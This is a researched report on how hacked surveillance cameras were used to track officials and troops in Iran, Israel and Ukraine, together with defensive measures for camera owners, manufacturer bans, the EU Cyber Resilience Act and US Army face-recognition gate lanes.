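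One camera showed the street where the bodyguards and drivers of senior officials often parked their own cars. Software added details to files on these men, including their addresses, working hours, routes to work and, most importantly, whom they protected. Intelligence officers call the result a "pattern of life". Once the analysts knew which guard worked for which official, they could infer the official's movements from the guard's car.

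The Associated Press gave a similar account three weeks later. Kang and Mednick (2026), in *Iran built a vast camera network to control dissent*, relied on an unnamed intelligence official with knowledge of the operation and an unnamed person briefed on it. The Financial Times' sources for the cameras were also two unnamed people. The sources may overlap, so the Associated Press report is only modest confirmation of the Financial Times report. Neither report explains how Israel got into the network. An intelligence service may also prefer stories about hacked cameras to stories about its informants.

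Even on this account, the cameras were only one of hundreds of sources used to find Khamenei. Intercepted signals, including those from the cameras and mobile phone networks, showed that his Saturday meeting was going ahead, but the Americans had a "more concrete" human source. Amit Assa, a former officer of Israel's domestic security service, told Kang and Mednick that cameras matter most as confirmation, because commanders find it easier to approve a strike when they can see the person's face.

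Iran had repeated warnings that its cameras were vulnerable. An exile group leaked footage from Tehran's Evin prison in 2021, and in 2022 another group claimed to have hacked more than 5,000 cameras around the city. According to Iranian lawmakers and an Israeli documentary, Israel used Tehran's cameras in June 2025 to locate and bomb a meeting of the Supreme National Security Council, injuring the president. That September, a senior member of parliament said publicly that Israel controlled the cameras at the city's intersections.

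### Iranian attempts in Israel and the Gulf

Iran was also targeting cameras in Israel and other countries. The security company Check Point monitors servers that it attributes to Iranian hackers. Check Point Research's *Interplay between Iranian Targeting of IP Cameras and Physical Warfare* (2026) reports a sharp rise in attempts to hack cameras starting on 28 February, the first day of the war. The attempts were in Israel, Qatar, Bahrain, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates and Cyprus, and then in parts of Lebanon. The hackers tried to exploit five known flaws in Hikvision and Dahua cameras, one of them known since 2017. The manufacturers had already issued fixes for all five.

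Check Point thinks Iran used cameras to see what its missiles had hit, and possibly to prepare some launches. It suggests that a wave of attempts to take over cameras could give early warning of an attack. Such a warning would be imprecise, because an earlier wave against Israel and Qatar came on 14 and 15 January, when Iran feared an American strike, more than six weeks before the war began. Check Point's figures count attempts, so they are better evidence of what Iran was interested in than of what it saw.

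The best-known case is a street camera facing the Weizmann Institute of Science in Rehovot. Yossi Karadi, head of Israel's National Cyber Directorate, has said that Iranian hackers got into it before a missile hit the institute in June 2025. There is no evidence that the footage guided the missile, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Выявлен взлом сотен камер наблюдения возле стратегических объектов* (2026). An attacker can find a large building on a map, so a camera is more useful afterwards, for seeing where the missile landed. The Financial Times reported that Iran used hacked cameras in Jerusalem during that month's war to see damage that Israel had censored from broadcasts.

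Iran used parking and road cameras to follow prominent Israelis it might attack, according to Karadi in The Jerusalem Post's *Hackers use cameras to track troops, military targets in Israel, Ukraine*.

In October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hackers had broken into more than 250 cameras in Israel in the year to April, some near strategic sites. Accounts of the investigation differ on who was responsible. NEWSru.co.il says specialists suspect a hostile state but have not identified the organisers, while 정 (2026), in *軍 헬기 위치까지 추적"⋯전쟁 정보망 된 민간 CCTV*, attributes the break-ins to groups linked to Iran. The targets included number-plate readers and cameras near military sites.

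### Other cases

Hamas, Ukraine's supporters and the Dutch have also taken over cameras. Two of the cases below come from press accounts of other outlets' reporting, Security Management's *Nation-States Use Compromised Surveillance Cameras for Targeting, Report Says* and InternetUA's *Хакери з РФ стежили за постачанням зброї Україні біля баз НАТО* (2026).

| Where | Who watched | What for | Reported by |
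|---|---|---|---|
| Crimea, 2022 | Pro-Ukrainian hackers | Tracking Russian helicopters and passing details of an air base to Ukraine's forces | 정 |
| Southern Israel, 2023 | Hamas | Watching army patrols before the attack of 7 October | Kang and Mednick, from Israeli media |
| Kyiv, by January 2024 | Russia | Observing air defences and infrastructure | Security Management, from Ukrainian officials |
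| Novorossiysk, by July 2026 | Ukraine | Guiding an underwater drone to a Russian vessel | InternetUA, from The Telegraph |

Dutch intelligence once hacked security cameras to watch a group of Russian hackers, according to *Inside Russia's Camera-Hacking Espionage Campaign* by the internet-scanning company Censys.

A hacked camera costs the attacker little and gives no sign that somebody else is watching. Security Management quotes the military researcher Peter W. Singer, who pointed out that the other side has already paid for the cameras and placed them around the city.

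### What AI changed

Until recently, people had some protection because there was too much footage to watch. Two hundred cameras produce 4,800 hours of video a day, and one analyst watching at normal speed for eight hours a day would need 600 working days to view it all. Kang and Mednick report that teams of analysts once took weeks or months to find a person or vehicle in large amounts of footage, and that software can now do it as the pictures come in, sometimes from a typed keyword.

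Software that links sightings makes unimportant cameras useful. It can combine sightings from a petrol station, a car park and a shop doorway into a route, although none of the three shows much by itself. It also lowers the accuracy an intruder needs, because somebody building a pattern of life can collect sightings for months, while a watchlist camera has to be right about one passer-by at one moment. If a search finds the same car outside the same gate on 18 of 20 working days, a few wrong matches elsewhere hardly matter.

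Some cameras now analyse their own video. Matt Brown, a security researcher quoted in Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran*, found more than 150 number-plate readers that anybody on the internet could watch, and they sent out each car's plate, make and model with the video. Some surveillance cameras send face templates, which are faces converted into searchable numbers, in the same way. An intruder on that connection gets the templates and could use template inversion to turn them back into pictures.

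### Which weakness, which defence

The NSA and its partners, Check Point, and the Dutch services publish advice for camera owners, and the three lists largely agree. Most of the Dutch advice applies to households as well as army bases. The table matches common weaknesses to the recommendations from these lists. Its last row adds a few measures against staff who misuse their access.

| Weakness | Defence |
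|---|---|
| Default, shared or guessable passwords | A unique password for each camera, a second login factor, and separate accounts for viewing and for administration |
| A feed that anyone on the internet can reach | No direct connection to the internet. Staff first log in to the site's own network through an encrypted link (a VPN) |
| Convenience features that open a path from outside | Switch off automatic port opening, peer-to-peer viewing and anonymous access |
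| Old software with known flaws | Prompt updates, models with several years of support, and replacement when support ends |
| Unencrypted video | Encrypted streams, so that someone on the route cannot watch |
| Cameras on the same network as office computers | A separate network for cameras, with no route to other systems |
| Nobody notices where the video goes | Allow outgoing connections only to listed addresses, and raise an alarm on any other |
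| A view of more than the camera needs | Turn, mask or remove the camera |
| Staff or contractors who misuse access | Individual accounts with few rights, regular account reviews, and logs that the user cannot edit |

Taking cameras off the open internet probably does the most to prevent takeovers, because it protects them even if somebody forgot a password or missed an update. In July 2026, Censys counted about 45,000 cameras in the Netherlands that anyone could reach from the internet, and 60,000 in Ukraine. Almost 2,000 of the Dutch devices appeared to have an unrepaired flaw that hackers were known to have used, or 541 if only flaws in the camera software itself are counted. Neither figure covers default passwords, which the GRU used to try to get into cameras. Censys sells a service for finding exposed devices, but it discloses these limits.

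A site that blocks incoming connections to its cameras is still exposed if the cameras can connect out to any address. Many cheap cameras open such connections so that the owner can watch from a phone. The camera regularly contacts the manufacturer's server, which connects the phone to it. In 2019, the security researcher Paul Marrapese found flaws that let him take over millions of these cameras, in some cases without a password.

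Monitoring outgoing traffic is also the measure most relevant to the Tehran case. If hackers really sent the city's video to Israel for years, it must have left through some network connection, where encryption would have hidden the pictures but not the amount of data. A camera sending 4 megabits a second produces about 43 gigabytes a day, and sending a second copy to a new address would double that. The copy may have left from a central server instead of the cameras, so an operator should monitor both.

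Putting cameras on a separate network protects them only if the equipment enforces the separation. The GRU's hackers designed some requests to reach cameras on a different network from the router receiving them. Separation also protects the rest of the site if a camera is hacked. 정 reports that cameras which companies and public bodies installed without telling their security staff have given hackers a way into internal computers. Karadi said in March 2026 that his directorate had blocked 50 camera break-ins that could have led further into a network.

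Encrypting the stream keeps out someone who taps the cable or wireless link, but not an intruder who logs in with a valid password, because the system decrypts the video for anyone who logs in. Signing the video doesn't help either, because a signature can reveal changes to the picture but not who has watched it.

Updates are the hardest of these measures to keep up, as the delays in the Schengen database showed. A border authority has particular reason to hesitate, because new software can change how well a camera matches faces or detects masks. It should test each update on a spare camera within days, since hackers can use a flaw as soon as it is published.

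These measures would have blocked the methods that the GRU and the Iranian hackers are known to have tried, which were default passwords and flaws that already had patches. Nobody outside the operation can say whether the measures would have kept Israel out of Tehran's cameras, because how Israel got in is not public.

### Cameras outside the fence

In early 2026 a poultry farmer in northern Israel noticed that his camera app had switched to Arabic. Israel's cyber directorate found that hackers had got into the camera, which had a view of security forces' movements near the Lebanese border. The directorate removed the intruders, improved the camera's security and turned the camera to face another way.

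Turning the camera away protects the troops even if somebody hacks it again, because an intruder can see only what is in the camera's view. The Dutch services advise owners to keep roads, ports and loading areas out of view and to mask sensitive parts of the picture. A camera at a military gate might record the driver's face but black out the vehicle yard behind. The camera has to apply the mask before it sends the video, or an intruder on its network could still see the yard.

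However, a base commander has no authority over cameras at the shop across the road. Gulf states had secured their oil facilities well before the war but realised only recently that street cameras could help an enemy choose targets, the security scholar Muhanad Seloom told Kang and Mednick. Ukraine has done the most about such cameras. According to 정, its authorities have found about 40,000 risky cameras since 2022 and either secured them or cut off access. In July 2026, Censys could still see more cameras than that in Ukraine, though most had no known flaw and many may overlook nothing of military interest.

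Guards should also look for cameras that nobody recognises. The Dutch services warn that an outsider may have placed such a camera on the site or pointed one at it.

### A sealed network can still fail

Sensitive sites often put their cameras on a network with no connection to the internet, which stops the mass scanning that the GRU and Iran relied on. Brown suspects that Tehran's cameras were also on a private network, and explains that an attacker who gets into one may not need a password to reach the cameras, because its designers assume that no enemy will ever be inside.

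An intelligence service can buy the same model of camera that its target uses and take it apart to find flaws that the manufacturer doesn't know about. It can tamper with equipment before delivery, as Israel did with the pagers it sold to Hezbollah through shell companies in 2024. (The Dutch services also advise buyers to consider a camera's country of origin, which the next section covers.) Or it can recruit someone who already has access. Marrapese told Kang and Mednick that people are "kind of the weakest link" and that an operator can do only so much about it.

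The operator can still limit how much one person gives away. Each camera on a sealed network should have its own password, and the recorder should accept video only from cameras that prove their identity with a cryptographic key. A technician who maintains 20 of a site's 400 cameras should have access to only those 20. An alarm on bulk copying would catch some thefts like the one at Anzalduas, but network controls will not detect a guard who films the monitor with a phone.

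### The builder's dilemma

Iran installed tens of thousands of cameras in Tehran in response to waves of protest. In the subway, it uses face recognition to identify women who do not wear the compulsory headscarf. Conor Healy, research director at the surveillance publication IPVM, finds it ironic that the camera networks authoritarian governments build to stay in power may make their leaders easier to find and kill.

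The more of a city a camera network covers, the more an intruder can learn by breaking into it. If the network can identify a protester by face, an intruder can use it to identify a bodyguard without having to build their own system. This problem is worst for a government that watches its whole population, but a democracy that covers its border roads with cameras faces a smaller version of it.

Russia appears to have drawn that conclusion about its own leader. After Khamenei's death, its security services shut down parts of the camera system that protects President Vladimir Putin and his closest aides, two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times, according to The Irish Times' *AI spying tools unnerve Putin as surveillance risks mount* (2026). The aim was to seal the system off from the internet, according to Modern Ghana's *Putin’s paranoia* (2026). The nearly 300,000 cameras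 that watch Moscow's residents belong to a separate system.

Removing cameras also carries a risk, because guards may then miss an intruder at the fence. At most sites, an intruder is more likely than a foreign service tapping the video. Khamenei might have died even without the traffic cameras, given the human source and his decision to meet above ground instead of in one of his two bunkers. A site can reduce the danger of tapping and still detect intruders by keeping cameras that watch a gate or a fence and reconsidering those that mainly record its own staff's daily movements. Deleting footage early also helps, because a hacker who gets in can then see only a few days of arrivals instead of a year's.

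## Does banning particular manufacturers make a site safer?

Banning a manufacturer protects a site against one danger, that a foreign government might use a camera's maker to get the site's pictures. A ban does much less against the hackers described in the previous section, who used factory passwords and unpatched flaws. Most bans target Hikvision and Dahua, two Chinese companies whose cameras are used worldwide. Both have sold cameras with serious flaws, but nobody has publicly shown that either company planted one for the Chinese state.

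### What the bans cover

| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Section 889 of the US defence authorisation act for 2019 | Federal agencies buying the equipment, or hiring companies that use it | Buyers with no federal contracts |
| The US communications regulator's Covered List | Approval of new models, and sales of older ones for security-related uses | Cameras already installed |
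| British instruction of November 2022 | New installations at sensitive government sites | Most other buildings |

Since 13 August 2019, Section 889 has barred US agencies from buying systems in which the listed equipment is a substantial or essential component (Federal Register, 2019). A year later the ban was extended to contractors, according to a further Federal Register notice. A firm that repairs gates at an army base can now lose the work because of a camera in its own warehouse, unless an exception or waiver applies. According to the Department of Defense, the ban covers Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua, along with their subsidiaries and affiliates. The department's 2026 rewrite of its purchasing rules, *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40*, kept the ban.

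The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has a wider reach, because almost every electronic product needs its approval before sale in the United States. It stopped approving new models from the listed makers in November 2022, but dealers could keep selling models it had already approved. On 26 June 2026, FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology* (2026) closed much of that gap by forbidding the import and marketing of the older models.

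The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that had argued for the change, described it as a bar on virtually all equipment from the companies listed by 2024 (FDD (2026)). For Hikvision and Dahua, the notice covers only equipment for public safety, government facilities, critical infrastructure and other national-security purposes, so a dealer may still import an older Hikvision model for a corner shop. The marketing ban also exempts devices sold for the federal government's own use. Section 889 is therefore what keeps the cameras out of a federal border post, while the FCC's rule matters more to a town's police force.

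Britain's instruction covers any maker subject to China's National Intelligence Law, rather than naming companies. Ministers also advised departments to keep these makers' cameras off their core networks at other sites, according to The Record's *British government bans Chinese surveillance cameras from sensitive locations*. DW reported that departments were also advised to consider replacing the cameras without waiting for a scheduled upgrade. The government aimed to finish removals by April 2025, according to a minister's letter quoted by the UK Defence Journal. In November 2025 the security minister told Parliament that removals were complete at all the sensitive sites "originally identified" (Jarvis (2025), in *China-manufactured Surveillance Equipment*). That statement does not cover any site that officials identified later.

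Australia began removing Hikvision and Dahua devices from government sites in February 2023, after a count found at least 913 of them at 250 or more sites, according to the trade magazine SDM. The count predates the removals, so it does not measure how much equipment remains.

### The lawsuits

Hikvision and Dahua challenged the FCC's 2022 rules in the federal appeals court in Washington. In 2024 the court upheld most of the rules but threw out their definition of "critical infrastructure", which included anything "connected to" an important sector and could have covered much of the economy. The FCC's new definition, adopted in July 2026, covers only systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on the country. Until the new definition takes effect, the June ban does not apply to cameras that guard critical infrastructure.

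Hikvision sued again in December 2025, this time challenging the FCC's power to restrict equipment the agency has already approved. The company argues that Congress never granted that power (Dreid, 2026, *FCC Overstepping Authority In Device Denials, Hikvision Says*). The judges did not seem persuaded at the October 2026 hearing, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Wary Of Hikvision Appeal Over FCC Device Denials*.

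Hikvision may not wait for the result. Security Today's *Hikvision to Withdraw from U.S. Security Camera Marketplace* (2026) reported on 2 December that the company had confirmed it would stop supplying cameras to the American market. The article adds that Hikvision is "not necessarily leaving" the country's security business.

### Old cameras and missing updates

The American rules let owners keep using the cameras they already have. A sales ban therefore doesn't immediately make a site with 200 Hikvision cameras safer, and it may make the site less safe if it also interrupts repairs.

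The FCC's rules forbid changes to equipment that it would no longer approve, and those changes can include security updates. The FCC has waived this rule for drones and routers until 2029. For other products, *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026) only proposes to allow basic updates to listed equipment. The same order requires a listed company to seek full certification for every modification. The radio maker Hytera asked the FCC to exempt spare parts, updates and replacements from the June ban, but the FCC refused, saying that allowing replacements would defeat the ban's purpose.

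An owner who keeps a banned camera should therefore find out whether it will still receive updates. If it will not, the owner should set an early date to replace it and, until then, keep it on a network where it can reach only its recorder.

### The case for judging a camera by its maker

Supporters of the bans point to China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. A company may therefore be unable to refuse a request or to tell its customers about one. Hikvision is also partly state-owned, according to SecurityWeek's *Canada Gives Hikvision the Boot on National Security Grounds*.

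An order to a manufacturer to tamper with its cameras could be useful for years because cameras need updates. Checking the signature on each update does not help if the manufacturer is acting under orders, because the harmful update will carry a valid signature. A laboratory test that finds nothing wrong with a camera in March does not cover the software it will run in June.

Hardware raises a similar worry. In its July order, the FCC argues that a hostile supplier could hide functions in a chip, where antivirus programs and firewalls are not designed to detect them, and that no update can reliably remove them. The order therefore bars approval of any device containing "logic-bearing" hardware, such as processors and circuit boards, from a listed company if the FCC would refuse that company's own version of the device. The rule took effect on 13 October 2026. Nine days later, the FCC blocked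 a dashboard camera and a wireless video transmitter with chips from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary that advertises built-in face detection (Smalley, 2026, *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei*).

Buyers often cannot tell who made a camera. The distributor ADI sold Dahua-made cameras under its own "Capture" brand, according to *Attorney General Hilgers secures commitment from Resideo and ADI* (Nebraska Attorney General's Office, 2026), which announced a settlement ending those sales in the state. The FCC describes another example involving Eken, a company outside the bans discussed here. In 2024 researchers disclosed flaws in Eken doorbell cameras that let strangers watch the video. Twelve days after an FCC commissioner wrote to retailers about the cameras, a firm called Converge Beauty obtained new approval numbers for "electrically identical" doorbells without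 submitting new tests. Eken employees had signed the paperwork.

Even a careful importer may struggle to comply with the component rule because, as the law firm Wiley points out in *Covered List Roundup*, there is no central list of the companies whose parts trigger it.

### Has anyone found a deliberate backdoor?

Researchers have documented serious flaws in Hikvision and Dahua devices. In 2017 a researcher reported a way to skip the login on many Hikvision cameras, and US officials gave the flaw the highest possible severity score. The same year another researcher found that outsiders could download the list of users and their scrambled passwords from some Dahua devices. In 2021 researchers found a flaw that let an intruder take full control of many Hikvision cameras without a password, and others that let intruders bypass the login on Dahua cameras. The companies issued fixes for all of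 these flaws.

The researchers who found the 2017 flaws called them backdoors, while both companies described them as vulnerabilities or coding mistakes. Code that bypasses the login may have been planted for spying or left over from a developer's testing, and it looks much the same either way. Watchful_IP, the pseudonymous researcher who found the 2021 Hikvision flaw, rejected the idea that the Chinese government had ordered it, arguing in part that a government would have hidden it better.

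Governments have not published stronger evidence. When Canada ordered Hikvision to close its business there in June 2025, the minister's statement did not specify how the company would harm national security, TRT World noted. Nebraska alleged "backdoors" in its announcement but gave no technical detail. The FCC relied on Congress's finding of unacceptable risk and added that no commenter in its 2026 proceeding had disputed the security concerns.

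The public case for banning particular manufacturers is based on what those companies could be forced to do, though intelligence agencies may know more than they publish, and a backdoor in a chip would be hard to find. That case is probably strong enough to justify a ban at a barracks or border post, because comparable cameras are available from other makers and a mistake could expose troop movements for years. It is weaker for a car park that faces nothing sensitive.

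### What happened at Verkada

In March 2021 hackers got access to about 150,000 cameras in places such as hospitals, schools, jails and Tesla premises. The cameras were sold by Verkada, a Californian company whose customers watch their video through its cloud service. The hackers had obtained the login for an administrator account that could open any customer's video, so even a hospital with strong passwords was exposed. In 2024 Verkada settled a case brought by the US Federal Trade Commission, which had accused it of poor security, and had to adopt a security programme with outside assessments.

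None of the bans would have kept Verkada's cameras out of a government building. The Verkada breach also shows that lasting access by the manufacturer is a danger wherever the manufacturer is based. If a supplier can open every customer's cameras, spies and criminals can reach them all by breaking into that one supplier, even if its own government never asks it for anything.

A camera's country of origin is a poor guide to whether it has the most common weaknesses. The default passwords and unpatched flaws that Russian and Iranian hackers tried can occur in any maker's equipment. A site that replaces its Hikvision cameras with another brand but keeps the factory password still leaves intruders the easiest way in.

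### The manufacturers' replies and the bill

Hikvision denies wrongdoing and called the Canadian order unfair, according to TechRadar's *Is the world's largest CCTV surveillance camera vendor going to be the*. It says its American lawsuit protects "the lawful interests of our customers and partners", according to *China's Hikvision Sues Challenging FCC Rules*. It also publishes an annual account of its security work, and Hikvision (2026) describes a scheme for measuring security at each stage of product development. But a company's description of its own process is weak evidence, and it cannot rebut the legal argument, because a well-run company can receive an order as easily as a careless one.

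Small dealers bear some of the cost. One installer told the FCC that all its revenue came from Hikvision and that it held $28,000 of inventory. Another dealer had $500,000 of inventory and relied on Hikvision for 30% of its revenue. The FCC replied that lost sales did not outweigh national security, and that the market had found alternatives.

The FCC estimates that its July order, which includes the component rule, will have one-time costs below $300 million and cost at most $40 million a year after that. It thinks the benefits could exceed $1 billion a year but concedes that they are difficult to quantify, so its conclusion that they outweigh the costs depends on a judgement about the threat. The cost estimate leaves out replacing cameras that owners already have.

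Suppose a site has 400 cameras and each costs $1,000 to replace, including labour, for a total of $400,000. If 60 of them show vehicle lanes, staff entrances or screens, replacing those first costs $60,000, and the rest of the budget can pay for a separate network and the regular updates that every camera needs. Britain set similar priorities by starting with its sensitive sites.

### Testing the product

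A buyer can also examine the camera itself. Five checks cover most of what a ban misses.

| Check | What the buyer asks for | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Parts list | The maker of each chip, and the name and version of each piece of software inside | A harmful part from a supplier nobody suspects |
| Signed updates | Proof that the camera rejects altered software, and the name of whoever holds the signing key | A harmful update that the key holder signs |
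| Independent review | A laboratory that takes the camera apart, reads the code and tries to break in | Functions that stay dormant during the test, and later versions |
| Support period | A date until which the maker will repair flaws | Whether the site installs the repairs |
| Duty to report flaws | A deadline for telling customers about a flaw or break-in | Flaws the maker does not know about or conceals |

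A parts list is most useful after a purchase. When somebody finds a flaw in a video component, an operator with lists for all its cameras can search them in minutes instead of asking every supplier and waiting for answers. The FCC has asked for comments on requiring such lists for hardware and software but has not yet required them.

Who controls the signing key for a device's software matters when assessing both the product and its maker. Two companies that make wireless modules gave the FCC opposite advice on when to treat a device as a listed company's product. Eagle Electronics wants an exception for a foreign design if an American firm alone controls the software and its updates, blocks every other update route and obtains an independent security evaluation. Telit Cinterion would count anyone who signs the software, runs the update servers or holds the keys as a producer. Control over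 updates is decisive in both proposals, and a border authority can ask any supplier who has that control.

Independent review matters because manufacturers do not always check themselves reliably. In 2026 the FCC demanded that Hikvision explain why it had declared devices compliant when its own test reports showed they were not. The dispute concerned radio rules rather than hacking, but a buyer who read only the declaration would have missed the failure.

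### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union is turning several of these checks into law. The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security requirements for products with digital parts, whatever country they come from. It entered into force in December 2024 and applies in stages.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any flaw that they know attackers are using. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. The reports go to national response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the duty also covers products already on the market.

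The main requirements start on 11 December 2027. From then on, manufacturers may not sell products with known exploitable flaws, and must ship their products with secure default settings. They must also list each product's main software components and provide security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected period of use if that is shorter. The list goes into the technical file for the authorities, so buyers who want to see it should ask for it in the contract. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

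The Act classes home security cameras and biometric readers as "important" products. Their makers may assess themselves only if they follow recognised European standards in full, and otherwise need an outside assessor. The Act also covers cloud services that a product needs to function, so a company set up like Verkada would have duties beyond the camera itself.

A Hikvision camera that meets the requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act can be sold in the EU, because the Act mainly tests the product and leaves questions of state influence largely to other rules. The main requirements won't apply to most cameras bought before December 2027, and a border authority that buys in 2026 may keep its cameras for ten years. It can write the Act's support period and reporting deadlines into its contract now. Armed forces will have to do this even after 2027 for equipment that a company develops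 exclusively for defence, because the Act exempts it.

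## What do armed forces require of their own face-recognition systems?

The US Army gives drivers precise instructions for its face-recognition lanes, but its public descriptions of the lanes set no limit on how often the cameras may be wrong. Its rules for storing and sharing biometric data are in a regulation that only people with a military access card can open. The best-documented loss of such data came from unencrypted handheld devices used in Afghanistan. Congress later ordered an encryption standard, which the Pentagon had not issued by August 2026. European armies also write their own requirements, because the EU's AI Act leaves out purely military systems.

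### Getting onto an American base

Automated Installation Entry (AIE) checks drivers at US Army gates. In an ordinary lane, a guard scans the driver's identity card and the system looks up whether the holder may enter. People with a Defense Department card don't need to apply, because the system registers them the first time a guard scans the card, according to Clarksville Now's *Fort Campbell adding new bar code scan for gate access*.

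Visitors to Fort Jackson in South Carolina apply online with their name, Social Security number and identity-card number, and the system runs a criminal background check, according to the U.S. Army's *Fort moving to automated pre-registration for post access* (2026). Grounds for refusal include an active arrest warrant, certain felony convictions in the past ten years, and a ban from any federal base. Approved visitors then use their driving licence as a pass. At Fort Riley in Kansas, only US citizens can apply online. Foreign visitors without a permanent resident card need a sponsor in the Defense Department and proof of lawful status, according to Fort Riley's *Visitor Info*.

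Fort Bragg's *Visitor Information* describes checks against FBI criminal and terrorist databases. Staff can also look up when and in which lane somebody entered. An official at Fort Campbell told Clarksville Now that Fort Bragg had confiscated about 3,000 illegally used cards in the system's first week. That figure is second-hand, but it suggests that guards had been missing many such cards.

*The Automated Installation Entry (AIE) System* (Li, 2025) reports that the Army reached its 100th AIE site in August 2025, after 15 years, and plans to pass 200 within the next five years, mainly by adding bases abroad. Kevin Palgutt, an Army security specialist, says crime fell by about 20% at most bases in the system's first year, and he attributes much of the fall to turning people away at the gate. The article gives no comparison with bases that lacked the system, and his claim concerns card checks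 rather than face recognition.

### What the face lane changes

A driver in Fort Riley's face-recognition lane stays about two car lengths behind the car ahead, rolls down the window and drives at 3 to 5 miles an hour while looking ahead. A camera compares the driver's face with photographs on file. If a light on the guard booth turns green, the driver continues without showing a card, according to a Fort Riley leaflet. The guard looks through the open window to confirm that the driver is the registered person.

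The lane is only for people driving alone. A car with passengers must stop so that the guard can scan everyone's credentials. A lone driver must also stop if the light stays off, which may mean that the driver isn't registered, the photograph is out of date or the system has a fault. Staff switch the cameras off in bad conditions and put up a "NOT IN USE" sign.

In this lane, the driver's face replaces the card. A stolen card is useless there, but an intruder no longer needs one. Since the driver doesn't claim a particular identity, the software apparently has to compare the face with everyone in the gallery (1:N). If a base had 50,000 registered people and a false match rate of one in a million per comparison, about 5% of strangers would match somebody.

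The guard is the remaining protection against such a match. But Palgutt's argument for the lane is that software identifies people much more efficiently than a guard looking at a photograph on a screen. A base that accepts this argument should not rely heavily on the guard to catch the software's mistakes. A card reader that works without stopping the car would give the lane a second, independent check.

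The Army expects the lanes to move more vehicles but gives no target for queues. Under Fort Riley's driving rules, a car 5 metres long would take up about 15 metres of lane, including the gap, so roughly one car would pass every 7 to 11 seconds, or 320 to 540 an hour. The official at Fort Campbell expected a card scan to take about three seconds, so any time saved must come mostly from drivers not having to stop and hand over a card.

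### From Redstone to Fort Riley

Redstone Arsenal in Alabama opened the Army's first face lanes on 15 March 2021. The software measured 14 points on the driver's face and compared them with a photograph held by the Defense Manpower Data Center, which keeps the Pentagon's personnel records (Weiss, 2021). Biometric Update's *U.S. Army trials face biometric access gates to secure Redstone Arsenal* reported that the base enrolled its card holders automatically and planned a trial of three to four months. Li calls the trial successful but gives no match or failure rates.

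| Site | Who may use it | Published accuracy requirement | If the face check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redstone Arsenal, 2021 | Lone drivers with a military card | None given | A guard inspects the card |
| Scott Air Force Base, 2023 (proposed trial) | Approved drivers, who stop at the reader | Software in the top five of NIST's rankings | Not stated |
| Fort Riley, planned from December 2025 | Lone drivers with any valid pass | None given | The driver stops and the guard takes over |

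Unlike Redstone, Fort Riley lets visitors with a registered licence or a paper pass use the lane, which enlarges the gallery. It also makes drivers open their windows, which gives the guard a better view. Redstone's commander advertised that drivers could keep their windows closed.

Scott Air Force Base in Illinois made the most extensive public request. DefenseScoop's *DOD considers facial recognition technology to speed up secure entry* reports that the Air Force wanted a 3D face reader for a lane that already read number plates. Biometric Update's *USAF considers adding face biometrics to plate reading at base* adds that the software had to run on equipment at the gate and work alongside a second form of identification. Both requirements make sense for a military gate, because local software keeps working when the network fails and a second form of identification limits the damage from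 a false match.

The requirement to rank in NIST's top five is weaker than it sounds, because NIST tests programs on stored pictures rather than on drivers behind a windscreen, and a ranking sets no maximum error rate. CBP's standard for departing travellers limits both false matches and missed matches. An armed force could publish similar limits without revealing much to an attacker.

The Army has released a single accuracy figure for another camera system, tested in 2024 at Blue Grass Army Depot in Kentucky. The software recognises faces as well as intruders, guns, fights and smoke. Biometric Update's *US Army base tests facial recognition, AI for threat detection, perimeter monitoring* gives its accuracy as about 97% without separating these tasks, so the software could still recognise faces poorly.

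### The regulation nobody outside can read

Army Regulation 25-99 took effect on 21 July 2026. According to *Biometric Program and DoD Biometric Data Management* (Zavada, 2026), it covers everyone in the Army who collects, stores, matches or shares biometric data, and the agreements under which partners receive it. It also sets rules for retention and security. Outsiders cannot check what those rules require because the Army's website restricts the text to holders of a common access card, the standard military identity card.

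The Army's Defense Forensics and Biometrics Agency maintains the central database for all the services, the Automated Biometric Identification System (ABIS). The 2022 directive on which the Army based the regulation made the Provost Marshal General, the Army's senior police officer, responsible for the programme (U.S. Army (2022)).

The Department of the Army's privacy notice *Defense Biometric Identification Records System* (2015) gives more detail, though the new regulation may have changed some of it. It lists locks, guards, access cards and authorised accounts as safeguards, but not encryption. The agency generally deletes a record 75 years after the year of its last update or when the military no longer needs it, whichever is later. This makes 75 years the minimum, whereas it is the maximum in the DHS biometric database.

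The notice lets the agency share records with American and foreign authorities for purposes including policing, immigration control and counterterrorism. The database can also exchange data with FBI and DHS databases, according to Biometric Update's *US Army signs directive to set policies for biometrics collection*.

### Soldiers, contractors and foreigners

The older public documents treat people differently according to their nationality and their connection with the armed forces.

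| Person | How the military gets the data | Rights under the US Privacy Act |
|---|---|---|
| Service members and civilian staff | Identity-card records, and enrolment for access | Yes, for citizens and permanent residents |
| Contractors | The same, or a background check for a pass | Yes, for citizens and permanent residents |
| Foreign military students and their families | Collection before travel, or on arrival | Usually none |
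| Visiting foreign officials | Collection only with approval from senior officials or the base's commander | Usually none |
| Foreigners met during operations | Collection in the field, if essential to the mission | Usually none |

The 2022 directive required a written plan before a unit could collect data on people with no link to the Defense Department. The plan had to state what the unit would collect, from whom, why and for how long. A lawyer reviewed it, and a general or senior civilian approved it. This requirement restrained a unit that wanted to photograph a village, but the villagers could not enforce it.

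The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Control and Accountability of DoD Biometric Data Collection Technologies* (2023) explains that the Privacy Act protects only US citizens and permanent residents. A later law gives citizens of at least 27 other countries some access to American courts, but the inspectors noted that none of the data they discussed was about people from those countries. An Afghan whose record wrongly describes him as a bomb-maker therefore has no right under the Act to see or correct it.

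### The devices from Afghanistan

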